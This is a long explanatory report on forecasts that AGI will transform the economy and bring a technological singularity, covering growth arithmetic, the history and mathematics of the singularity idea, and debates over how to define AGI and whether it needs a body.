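# Will artificial general intelligence transform the economy and bring a technological singularity? The forecasts and the arguments for and against

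## The forecast and what would make it true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, meaning anything a person can do through a computer. Some definitions also include physical work. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress drives further progress and becomes so fast that nobody living before it could predict life after it. Some leaders of AI companies and some researchers expect AGI to become the largest source of economic change and to set off a singularity, possibly within ten years. Most economists who have studied the question expect a large but much slower effect. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 per cent to annual growth over the next decade.

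Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, presented the optimistic forecast to economists, bankers and policymakers on 17 October 2026. He was giving the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. In the text he published in *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) wrote, "The singularity is here." He said US output could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030, up from just over 30 trillion now, but admitted that the figure "sounds very outlandish", according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). For that to happen, AI models would have to spread into the economy in the coming year, a condition quoted in Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

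Clark based his argument on AI's effect on science. For half a century, he said, most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less out of each one, because new ideas have become harder to find. AI systems can now do part of that research themselves. They have helped to solve famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Drugs that AI largely designed are in trials, and AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own. Software is also easy to copy. Clark had taken almost 40 years to gather the experience for the speech, and there is only one of him. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that he asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies at once. He then described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries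 improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure lets people build better AI.

A solved mathematical problem is stronger evidence than Clark's figure for his own company, because it is a real addition to knowledge. He says Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, but nobody knows how much research progress results from the extra code.

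Others in the industry have made claims like his. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of standing in its foothills. All three men have built companies that sell AI, and a grand forecast is good for business. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes that complaint about Altman and Elon Musk. He adds that Altman never defined "singularity" in a blog post he wrote on the subject a year earlier, and doubts that anyone knows what the word means.

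The forecast claims that AGI will become the largest driver of economic change and that it will lead to a singularity. AI could cause a bigger boom than electrification did without leading to a singularity, so evidence for the boom is not necessarily evidence for the singularity. Judging even the more modest claim, that AGI will be the largest driver, requires a few terms from economics and a little arithmetic.

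### Output, productivity and compound growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains it through tasks, such as a nurse drawing blood, charting a patient's vital signs and ordering supplies for the ward. All the tasks that people in the United States perform in a year, together with the machines and software they work with, produce over 30 trillion dollars of value. GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in this total after inflation, so a doubling of every price would not count as growth if nothing else changed.

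An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more in each hour. For example, if hours worked grow by 0.5 per cent in a year and output per hour grows by 1.5 per cent, GDP grows by about 2 per cent. Output per hour, called labour productivity, rises when workers get more equipment, which economists call capital, or when they find better ways to work with the equipment they have. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, is meant to capture these better methods and is the usual measure of technological progress.

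Someone who does a tax return with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant is better off, but the accountant's fee no longer counts towards GDP. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) warn in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that, for reasons like this, GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI. But nearly all the forecasts use GDP, so it is the measure we can compare them by.

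Growth compounds, so each year's percentage applies to a total that includes earlier growth. After t years at an annual growth rate g, output is (1 + g)^t times its starting level. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 per cent, that is 0.693 / 0.0198, or about 35 years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
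|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Small differences in the left-hand column become very large ones in the right-hand column. Moll and Imas therefore advise people to ask first how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate this implies. They suspect most people would think twice as rich is a lot, but that takes growth of only 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make the country ten times as rich over the same period. Economists generally reserve "explosive growth" for rates about ten times today's, roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year or more.

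Growth is unlikely to jump overnight, and each year in which AI doesn't raise measured growth increases the rate needed later to reach a given target for the 2030s. If an economy is to double in 15 years but grows at its old rate of 2 per cent for the first five, it has to grow at 6.1 per cent a year for the remaining ten. For a tenfold rise over the same period with the same slow start, the later rate is almost 25 per cent a year.

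### When AI would be the largest driver

The US economy now grows by about 2 per cent a year. If it would keep growing at that rate without AI, AI becomes the larger source of growth once it adds more than 2 percentage points, taking total growth above 4 per cent. This is a strict test because it compares AI with all other sources of growth combined, including a growing workforce, new buildings and machines, and every other invention. AI could overtake each of these individually while adding much less than 2 points.

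Even the strict version does not need a singularity. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find a baseline of 4 to 5 per cent much more reasonable, though they stop short of calling it a forecast. If AI lifts growth from 2 per cent to that range, it contributes 2 to 3 points. The largest-driver claim is then true, except at 4 per cent, where AI only ties with the 2 points from everything else. So on this half of the forecast, Clark and two of his critics disagree less than the word "singularity" suggests.

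We can apply the same test in dollars to the scenarios behind Clark's number. His 44 trillion is the highest of three scenarios for 2030 that Anthropic's economists published in September 2026, all at 2025 prices. Their percentages imply that GDP without AI would be about 33.5 trillion dollars in 2030, some 2.8 trillion above the current 30.77 trillion. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds another 0.5 trillion, which fails the test. In the "substantial" scenario, AI adds about 2.8 trillion, the same as everything else combined, which is almost exactly at the threshold. In the "extreme" scenario, AI adds nearly 11 trillion, about four times the rest. Reaching 44 trillion from today's level would take average growth of 7.6 per cent a year if the count starts in 2025, and 9.6 per cent if it starts in 2026.

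The 44 trillion dollars does not measure the singularity Clark had just announced, though his listeners could easily have thought it did. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the technical report behind the figure, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) attach no probabilities to their scenarios, state that these are not predictions, and note that their model cannot generate a singularity. Little of the figure comes from faster science, which was the centre of Clark's case. Faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent in all three scenarios, though the economists think this estimate is probably too low because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. Nearly all of the growth comes from AI doing existing office and professional work. The figure therefore illustrates an extreme case of the largest-driver claim and gives hardly any support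 to the singularity claim.

The test is hard to apply for two reasons. First, statisticians can observe only total growth, so the 2 per cent that would have happened without AI is always an estimate. One good year proves little, since economies also grow fast when they recover from a recession. Second, the extra growth may not last. If AI makes the economy 30 per cent more productive, with the gain spread evenly over ten years, growth runs at about 4.7 per cent for the decade and then falls back to 2. The country stays richer for good, but its economy grows no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect, and AI Frontiers describes it as the usual pattern for earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. A level effect of that size would make AI the largest driver of growth for ten years.

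A singularity requires progress to keep speeding up because of its own earlier results, so a single large gain is not enough. Even an economy that grew by 15 per cent every year, doubling about every five years, would not meet this requirement, because its growth rate would be constant. No large economy has grown that fast for long. Clark and others expect the acceleration to come from AI that improves AI. In a May 2026 essay in *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) argued that AI research will become automated from end to end, and thought that a model might train its own successor within a year or two, at least in a demonstration with a model less capable than the leading ones.

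AI could also transform the economy by changing who earns what well before output explodes, and some people could lose their careers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent by 2030, while total labour income hardly changes.

### The steps between AGI and the forecast

The full forecast depends on six things. Developers have to build AGI. AGI has to speed up research, including research on AI itself. Machines have to replace human labour across most of the economy. Few essential tasks can still require people, because those that do would hold back everything that depends on them. Physical capacity, such as power stations, chip factories, laboratories and robots, has to expand to match. Firms have to adopt the technology and reorganise their work around it.

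The largest-driver claim can be true even if some of these steps fail. AI that took over a large part of office work could add 2 percentage points to growth for some years without speeding up research much and without any robots. The singularity claim needs more of the steps to hold, which makes it less likely. If each of the six steps had an independent 80 per cent chance, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time. Success at an early step would raise the odds of the later ones, though, because AGI that was good at engineering would also help to design the robots and the power stations. Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind double-digit growth, from automation across the whole economy to buyers for all the output, and argue that all five have to hold.

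Clark has sounded less sure of the last step than of the others. A month before the lecture, he expected AI to get "really, really good" but to spread through the economy more slowly, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). In Bangkok, he assumed for his 44 trillion dollar figure that AI would spread within a year. As a reason to think it might, he told the editor of the IMF's magazine that AI got better at coding slowly and then, in about 2024, suddenly spread through software engineering, according to Bhatt's *Bangkok*. But programmers work entirely on computers and can often test the result within minutes, advantages that hospitals and building firms don't have.

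## What a technological singularity is

Marcus's complaint that Altman never defined "singularity" applies to most people who use the word. Writers have used it to mean a future nobody can predict, machines that design ever better machines, or technological progress in general speeding up. A person can believe in one of these and reject the others, and each requires different evidence.

### The history of the word

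The earliest known use of the term in this sense is in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam, also a mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how quickly technology and ways of life were changing. History seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam did not say when the conversation took place or what would cause the break, and he mentioned neither intelligent machines nor infinite growth. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, which he may not have, he was describing a loss of predictability rather than growth towards infinity.

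In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a process that could cause a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could then design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". A machine that was better at mathematics than any person but worse at planning experiments than a good biologist would not meet his definition. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

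Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in print in 1983 and made it famous with a later essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He argued that greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unpredictable, bringing "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Such intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge compared the change to the rise of humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out ideas in their heads. He expected faster minds to outpace humans in the same way. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

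Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. By Vinge's standard, AI that doubled US output without surpassing human intelligence would not be a singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, expected nonbiological intelligence to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far surpass it, because information technology keeps accelerating and machines can share knowledge instantly. He also expected people to merge with this intelligence through tiny robots in their bodies and brains. In *The Singularity Is Near*, published the same year, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*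 in 2024. He thus put 16 years between the two events, whereas Vinge thought the post-human era might begin a month or two, or even a day or two, after the breakthrough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted these ideas into schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He thought their core claims supported each other but the strong versions were contradictory. If technology follows smooth curves, we can date future inventions, but that would be impossible if only a superhuman mind can foresee what a superhuman mind will do. Progress would also depart from the old curve if AI speeds up research. This objection applies to Kurzweil. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that outsiders cannot easily see past, but he also predicted that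 the civilisation of 2099 would have a computing capacity of 10^60 calculations per second.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to turn the idea into an argument that people could check step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense, whether or not anything becomes infinite. His argument runs as follows:

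1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He set aside the possibility that a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest would stop the process. The argument also requires that we can measure intelligence and compare it between systems, which he assumed for simplicity. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

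Economists define a singularity in terms of economic growth, which they can compare with national statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which growth would accelerate sharply. He thought this depended mainly on how easily information, meaning computers, software and data, can replace conventional inputs such as labour and ordinary machinery. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing takes over more and more of production and raises overall growth; otherwise, slow-growing inputs continue to limit production. An economic singularity in this sense requires neither a superhuman mind nor an infinite quantity. Nordhaus's tests suggested that it was not near.

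### Three shapes of growth

Chalmers's strict sense comes from the mathematics of feedback. He illustrated it with a "speed explosion", an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years their designers work, and AI systems running on those computers become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. If this continued without limit, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, but Chalmers expected the laws of physics to prevent that.

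Researchers usually write this kind of feedback as an equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology or AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly the present level affects that speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), which behaves differently depending on whether r is below, at or above 1.

If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A still increases, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

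For example, if r = 2, k = 0.02 and A = 1 at the start, the solution is A = 1 / (1 − 0.02t), where t is the number of years. Growth starts at 2 per cent a year and rises to 4 per cent by year 25, when A reaches 2. A reaches 4 in year 37.5, with growth at 8 per cent, and reaches 8 in year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the times for all the doublings add up to 50 years, and in year 50 the formula divides by zero.

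For most of that time, the curve looks unremarkable. After ten years, A is 1.25, compared with 1.22 for ordinary exponential growth from the same start, and few real measurements could detect the difference. The date when A becomes infinite also depends heavily on r. With the same k and the same start, it arrives after 1 / (k(r − 1)) years, which is 100 years if r is 1.5 and 500 years if r is 1.1.

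Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that he is not sure any researcher in the field expects it to happen. He takes the predicted infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before that date. The model could still be right about nearly everything that matters until then. In the example, growth reaches 20 per cent a year in year 45, when A is 10. If a physical limit stopped A at 1,000 times its starting level, A would reach that limit only 18 days before year 50.

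### Growth that accelerates for ever and stays finite

In the equation above, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = kA log A

where the growth rate is k log A. The rate rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential, but it rises slowly enough that A is finite at every date. With k at 0.02 again and A starting at 2.718, whose natural logarithm is 1, growth begins at 2 per cent. It reaches 4 per cent in year 35, 8 per cent in year 69 and 16 per cent in year 104.

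A never becomes infinite here because its doubling times shrink too slowly. The first three doublings take about 26, 17 and 13 years, and the tenth takes less than five. Later doublings take roughly 50/n years each, where n is the number of the doubling, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any number, so the total time has no limit. In the r = 2 example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is only 50 years. Ord's general test adds up the time needed for every small gain in A, all the way to infinity. For a growth law dA/dt = f(A), this means integrating 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, and there is a singularity only if the result is finite.

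The table compares the cases as multiples of the starting level. All of them begin at 2 per cent a year.

| Growth law | Year 25 | Year 45 | Year 49 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.22 | 2.25 | 4 |
| r = 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.66 | 2.72 | 7.4 |
| A log A | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.57 | 595 |
| r = 2 | 2 | 10 | 50 | infinite | no value |

Someone measuring progress in year 25 would have trouble telling the last two rows apart, even though the curve in one of them ends 25 years later.

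A formula like A log A could describe real research. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had used the same reasoning two decades earlier. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) recounts that he derived formulas that reach infinity in an appendix to his 2005 book, then dismissed them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter. According to Ord, Kurzweil found A log A more plausible for that reason. So the best-known advocate of the singularity did not expect a mathematical one. In his epilogue, he estimated that the whole universe could compute a finite amount, about 10^90 calculations per second.

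Considering only the equation, A log A is a narrow case between exponential growth and growth to infinity. But Ord thinks this accelerating but finite growth is more likely for AI, because AI systems improve in rounds. Unless the rounds keep getting shorter without limit, only a finite number can happen in a finite time, and they cannot produce an infinite result.

### Infinities that come from the measure

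A quantity can reach infinity even when little else changes. Suppose an AI system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. It fails on one task in 10 at first, one in 20 after five years and one in 100 after nine. After ten years it gets everything right, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. That number follows an r = 2 curve exactly, with a singularity in year ten, but accuracy rises by only one percentage point that year, as it does in every other year.

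The outline of this example comes from Ord, who calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. In the mathematical description of a black hole that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, a quantity went to infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he had used. The infinity at the centre remained when they changed coordinates.

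The same caution applies to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model can complete with a set reliability. Ord points out that a model with an infinite time horizon would merely be perfect at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

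Changing the scale can also make growth look faster or slower without any change in the machines. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A claim that AI capability is growing "exponentially", or faster, therefore means little until we know the scale. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a singularity, because if a number goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. GDP leaves less room for choosing a scale, since it is measured in money.

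### What would count as evidence

If "singularity" means unpredictability, the evidence for one would be informed forecasts failing at shorter and shorter range. A few surprises would not be enough, since the internet surprised people too. We would want to see forecasters who once did reasonably well five years ahead become unable to predict one year ahead.

An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to design better successors, with each generation speeding up the next. Fast progress alone does not prove that this is happening, because AI companies also keep adding chips and staff. Nor does a large speed-up from AI that happens only once. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the old rate. That could be dangerous and would change the world, but the growth curve would keep the same shape.

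Kurzweil's meaning of singularity, accelerating technology, is the easiest to satisfy. Long-run improvement in computing already supported it in 2005, so further improvement of the same kind cannot show that something new began in 2026. The dates he predicted are a better test, and the first, 2029 for human-level AI, is close.

No finite set of measurements can prove that a mathematical singularity lies ahead, because growth can slow down or speed up later. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every date, though many people would call it an explosion in progress. Ord still counts rising returns as some evidence for a singularity and falling returns as some evidence against one.

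Evidence for Nordhaus's economic singularity would be GDP growth that kept accelerating as computing took over more of production. A one-time rise in the level of GDP would not be enough.

Clark's announcement is easier to defend under some of these meanings than others. According to Asianet Newsable, he said in Bangkok that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", and that he expected science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. His full wording was more careful than "the singularity is here", since he was announcing the start of a process whose main effects are still to come. Five months earlier, in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), he had published a short story imagining what a good singularity might look like.

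His evidence supports part of Good's idea, because AI systems now do some of the intellectual work that leads to better AI. It does not show that each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. The announcement cannot refer to an economic singularity, because US growth has not taken off, or to a mathematical one, because nothing has become infinite. The definition based on unpredictability also fits poorly, because he illustrates his case with a scenario for US output in 2030.

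That leaves Chalmers's loose sense, in which technology changes ever faster and the consequences are hard to foresee. "Is here" can have that meaning or, read generously, can refer to the early part of an intelligence explosion. Vinge would probably have wanted more, because he kept the word "singularity" for what happens once machines are more intelligent than we are. He also listed symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approached, including automation of higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas that quickly become commonplace. Most of what Clark described in Bangkok would fit on that list.

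## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Good, Vinge and Chalmers all reasoned about machines at least as intelligent as people, and none of them required the machine to have a body. Whether general intelligence needs one depends partly on how the term is defined. A system that can do any desk job but cannot change a tyre is an AGI under some definitions and not under others. There is also a factual dispute about whether a system could become generally intelligent without ever acting in the physical world. Even a system that runs on a server and does accounts might have needed a robot's cameras and arms during training.

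### What the definitions count

Early ideas of machine intelligence included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports. A later test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind computing.

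OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention physical work, so whether a system without a robot could qualify depends on how much work is done through a computer. Suppose "most" means more than half of all work by value, and computer tasks make up 60 per cent of that value. The system would then have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of those tasks. If computer tasks make up only 45 per cent, no system without a robot could qualify.

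In "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI had robots in mind when it defined AGI, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. That inference is weaker now that OpenAI has returned to robotics. Their own definition deliberately leaves out physical tasks, because they think physical skill makes a system more general but should not be required. To reach "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to most people's idea of AGI, a system must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher. Their scheme requires only that a system be capable of the work, so it would still count as AGI if the law barred its use in every office.

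In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems in ten areas taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The theory includes 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory ones that Hendrycks and colleagues left out. They wanted to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors", and they warn that the score does not predict automation. The score also leaves out autonomy, which OpenAI's charter requires, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

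Tests of general intelligence give very different results when they count physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score in which sensorimotor ability counts for half, so a system with perfect cognitive marks and no sensorimotor ability would get 0.5 out of 1. A Metaculus forecasting question, reproduced by Mantic, requires a general AI to pass a two-hour Turing test and to assemble a model Ferrari when equipped with suitable robotic parts. Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists control of a body or robot among the abilities to test, but leaves touch and smell for later versions. Whether a chatbot could pass depends on how testers combine its score for movement with its scores for text and speech, which is not yet settled.

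*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement, and that physical tasks are no harder to turn into a test than mental ones. That seems right as far as it goes, but there is a practical reason to keep the two apart. Office work and physical work may become automatable many years apart, and a single date for "AGI" would hide the gap. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, treats "physical AGI" as a separate goal, meaning a system that works across different tasks, places and robot bodies, and learns new skills without a redesign. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out levels for robots modelled on those for self-driving cars. Some forecasts combine mental and physical abilities, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which includes capable robots in its scenarios for advanced AI.

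Whether AGI is already here depends on how it is defined. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued in February that it is. By Johnson's account for the University of California, they require the broad competence, with some depth, that we accept as general intelligence in an individual person, but not perfection or a body. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Brockman had hinted at his meaning some months earlier, when he said that he considered AGI 70 to 80 per cent reached. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him describing it as AI that can do almost any intellectual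 task people do on a computer.

Marcus, the cognitive scientist, sets a higher standard. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. An earlier list of his included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. No system has shown that it can do that as reliably as a competent cook, so anyone who requires it would say that general intelligence has not yet arrived, while Chen and colleagues think it arrived before Astra came out. The cognitive definition is more useful for this report's forecast because it lets us consider the success or failure of robots separately.

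### The case for a body

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more definitions, so the learner never finds out what the characters stand for. Harnad's solution was to tie a set of basic words to the senses and define other words from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise a zebra on first seeing one. A program that has only text lacks this link between basic words and the senses. The zebra example requires sight but not the ability to handle objects, although Harnad himself had robots in mind.

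Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Most robots of the time built a detailed internal model of a room, planned a route through the model and then moved. Brooks instead built robots without such a model, from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors to motors. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and another sent it towards places it could see. His robot Herbert collected drink cans from offices while storing almost nothing in memory, because it could look again if it needed to know where something was. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, and very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly easy once an animal can move and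 perceive well.

Machines have since learned to use language before mastering movement, the opposite of the order Brooks's argument would suggest. Programs wrote essays and proved theorems before robots could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, a pattern that roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Brooks could still reply that people with bodies wrote the programs' training text, and that the programs may depend on those people's experience.

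Some experimental evidence suggests that acting teaches things that watching does not. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The walkers learned to guide their movements by sight, for example by stretching out their paws as a surface came near. The passengers did not, but they caught up after a couple of days of walking freely. The experiment is good evidence that animals need movement to learn to coordinate eye and paw, but it is only weak evidence about whether skills like mathematics require a body.

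Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes the argument with numbers. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company is building "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next. LeCun thinks that language models are useful but cannot reach human-level intelligence by themselves, and he compares their training text with what a four-year-old has seen. In the version he has used in recent lectures, the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have 2 million fibres that each carry about 1 byte a second:

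16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At 3 bytes each, that is 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A person reading 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to read it all.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on assuming 1 byte per fibre. In early 2024 LeCun assumed 10 bytes and a smaller model, and calculated that the child received about 50 times as much data as the model. Measurements support the lower number. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, a little over 1 byte per fibre. At that rate the child and the model receive about the same amount of data. The child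 still gets a great deal of data from a source other than text, and learns to talk after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, while the model needs trillions.

Counting bytes is a crude measure because one second of vision looks much like the next. LeCun replies that the repetition helps, because a system can learn to predict only what is partly predictable. Children born blind are a harder case for him, since they develop general intelligence without any of the visual data in his calculation. They still touch, hear and move, so they are a counterexample to his calculation but not to Harnad's or Brooks's arguments.

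LeCun's argument doesn't require a body either. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, but that a simulated one might be enough. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) goes further and treats a body as the foundation of general intelligence, because a body gives a system goals and the means to act on them. Software agents that browse, type and run programs challenge that view because they pursue goals without a body.

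### What a system can learn without one

People who think a body is unnecessary often point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked for decades through text and a speech synthesiser. Chen and colleagues use him to argue that intelligence does not require motor skill. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) adds Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, and proposes a "Helen-Hawking" AGI that thinks at human level and deals with the world through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Both examples support leaving physical skill out of the definition of AGI, but they are much weaker evidence that a mind can learn without a body, because Hawking had an ordinary childhood and fell ill at about 21, and Keller learned language through touch.

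A better reply is that text already contains other people's experience. Hendrycks and colleagues include a sample question about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and a model can answer it from written descriptions alone. Models that also train on pictures and video can connect the word "zebra" with what a zebra looks like, which partly meets Harnad's demand. Harnad still considered language models ungrounded in 2024, but he suggested that regularities in very large amounts of text were helping them do better than he would have expected.

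Researchers have looked for this kind of knowledge inside models using probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, yet a probe could recover the state of nearly every square. When the researchers altered this internal record of the board, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position, so the network was using the record to make its predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered the rough latitude and longitude of real places and the dates of historical events from a language model.

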